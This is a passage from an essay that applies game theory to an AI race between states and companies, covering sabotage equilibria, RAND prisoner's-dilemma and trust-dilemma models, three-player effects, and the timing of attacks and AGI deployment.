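If A joined B in firing at C every turn, C would lose an average of three steps a turn and could advance only one. C could not finish until the attacks stopped, but A and B would not be advancing either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that mutual deterrence slows both sides' AI development, whereas racing speeds it up. Barnett and Scher suggest that the threat of sabotage might keep progress slow even without attacks.

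Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, shows how a threat can have this effect. Two players may shoot at each other on every turn, and each cares only about staying alive. If both always shoot, neither gains by stopping. They can also stay at peace if each threatens to answer a first shot by shooting on every turn after it, because then neither gains by shooting first. If each player hits half the time and values each turn 90 percent as much as the one before, constant shooting gives them only 42 percent of what they would get from peace.

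A hit in Kehagias's duel is fatal, so the player who shoots first may escape retaliation. If shots only delay a rival, it can still retaliate, which should make the threat of retaliation stronger. But AI rivals want to win as well as survive, and a state that expects to lose the race has less to gain from peace.

Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to blame. Harbring and colleagues repeated their experiment with another 90 students. This time, before choosing their effort in each round, players learned who had just sabotaged them. Players were more likely to attack someone who had attacked them in the previous round. Attacks on a lone favorite fell from 74 to 56 percent, but sabotage did not fall in groups of three equal players. If states behave similarly, they may use untraceable cyberattacks more freely than drones or missiles, which are usually easier to trace.

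### What do RAND's two-player models leave out?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the AI race as a game between two countries that cannot sabotage each other. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI receives F and the other receives S. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is below 1/2. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

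The last two columns use illustrative values of F = 10, S = 2 and x = 1/4.

| Choices | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | (F + S)/2 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both accelerate | (F + S)/2 − c each | 5 each | 3 each |
| Only one accelerates: faster country | (1 − x)F + xS − c | 7 | 5 |
| Only one accelerates: slower country | xF + (1 − x)S − c | 3 | 1 |

If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (1/2 − x)(F − S) is greater than c. If c is 3, each country will go slowly if it expects its rival to, and accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Cooperation can then last if each trusts the other.

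*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real race is like the second case, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its account, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing toward it would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. The RAND model does not determine which case applies, because that depends on how governments judge the risks.

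The second RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage between the United States and China. Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the contest less stable. Only the final version, with accumulating existential risks, creates conditions for cooperation in support of nonproliferation.

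In the race with setbacks, mutual sabotage can be an equilibrium. The following numbers are illustrative and are not Root's. Suppose B and C each value a one-step lead over the other at four times the value of one step of their own progress. An average shot again sets the target back 1.5 steps.

| | C advances | C fires at B |
|---|---|---|
| B advances | 1 each | B −2.5, C 2 |
| B fires at C | B 2, C −2.5 | −1.5 each |

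Each player does better by firing whatever the other does, so both fire and both move backward.

Adding A changes the answer, and the only equilibrium is now for everyone to advance. Suppose each player cares about its average lead over its two rivals, still with a weight of four. If everyone advances, each gets a payoff of 1. If B fires at C, B makes no progress, gains half a step on C and loses a full step to A, for a payoff of −1. Firing leaves B two points worse off than advancing, whatever the others do.

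A two-player model can therefore overstate how much sabotage to expect if a third competitor is close behind. If the third is so far back that the other two ignore it, the contest is effectively a duel. Two players may be a reasonable simplification for states, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, but it is a worse one for companies, because several developers are near the frontier.

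### When can a short delay decide the contest?

The timing of a shot matters because the effects of many attacks fade, and a late attack leaves the target less time to recover. If setbacks lasted forever and nobody could respond, losing three steps would delay the target by three turns whether it lost them early or late.

The recovery formula for chips shows how much timing can matter. If a program's compute doubles every nine months, destroying 90 percent of its chips a year before a decisive training run delays the run by about four months. Destroying only 40 percent on the day the run was due to start delays it slightly longer, by 9 · log₂(1.4) = 4.4 months. A well-timed attack can therefore achieve as much with less than half the force. If the attacker would have finished two months after its rival, either delay is enough to win.

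Late attacks also leave less time to shoot back. Suppose B has taken the lead by hitting C and needs k more turns to win, and one hit by C would reverse the result. If C fires every turn and hits half the time, B wins with probability 1/2^k. That is 1 in 16 if B needs four turns and 1 in 2 if it needs one. A rival may still retaliate after the race ends, but that may be too late to change who won.

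Finish lines also weaken the promises that keep players from attacking. Abraham and colleagues note that if both sides know how many rounds remain, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can last if the end is uncertain and the players care enough about the future. In another version of the model, AGI arrives with a fixed probability each round, and each country commits to one pace until it does. With the numbers above and c = 1, if the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round, a country keeps to the baseline pace when this earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 percent, the baseline pace has to earn at least 1 more per round.

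People also sabotage one another more when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes is wider, as the economist Edward Lazear showed in 1989. Narrowing the gap reduces sabotage, but also effort. There is some evidence from Spanish soccer, where teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls, after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. In AI, the gap would be widest if an early lead became lasting dominance, which RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage" when the lead is economic.

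Waiting to attack is an advantage except against chip factories, because the effects of those attacks take so long to build up. Late attacks work best against things the rival needs immediately, such as a data center's power supply or a training run in progress.

An attacker that waits also risks waiting too long. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where deploying later is safer but the first to deploy takes the prize. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so fear of one gives neither player a reason to let the other go first. Both deploy too early, and in what the paper calls the "suicide region" they do so even though they expect to lose by it on average. Players under this pressure may finish well before an attacker expects. If a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of finishing unnoticed,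 an attacker that waits a year has a 46 percent chance of being too late.
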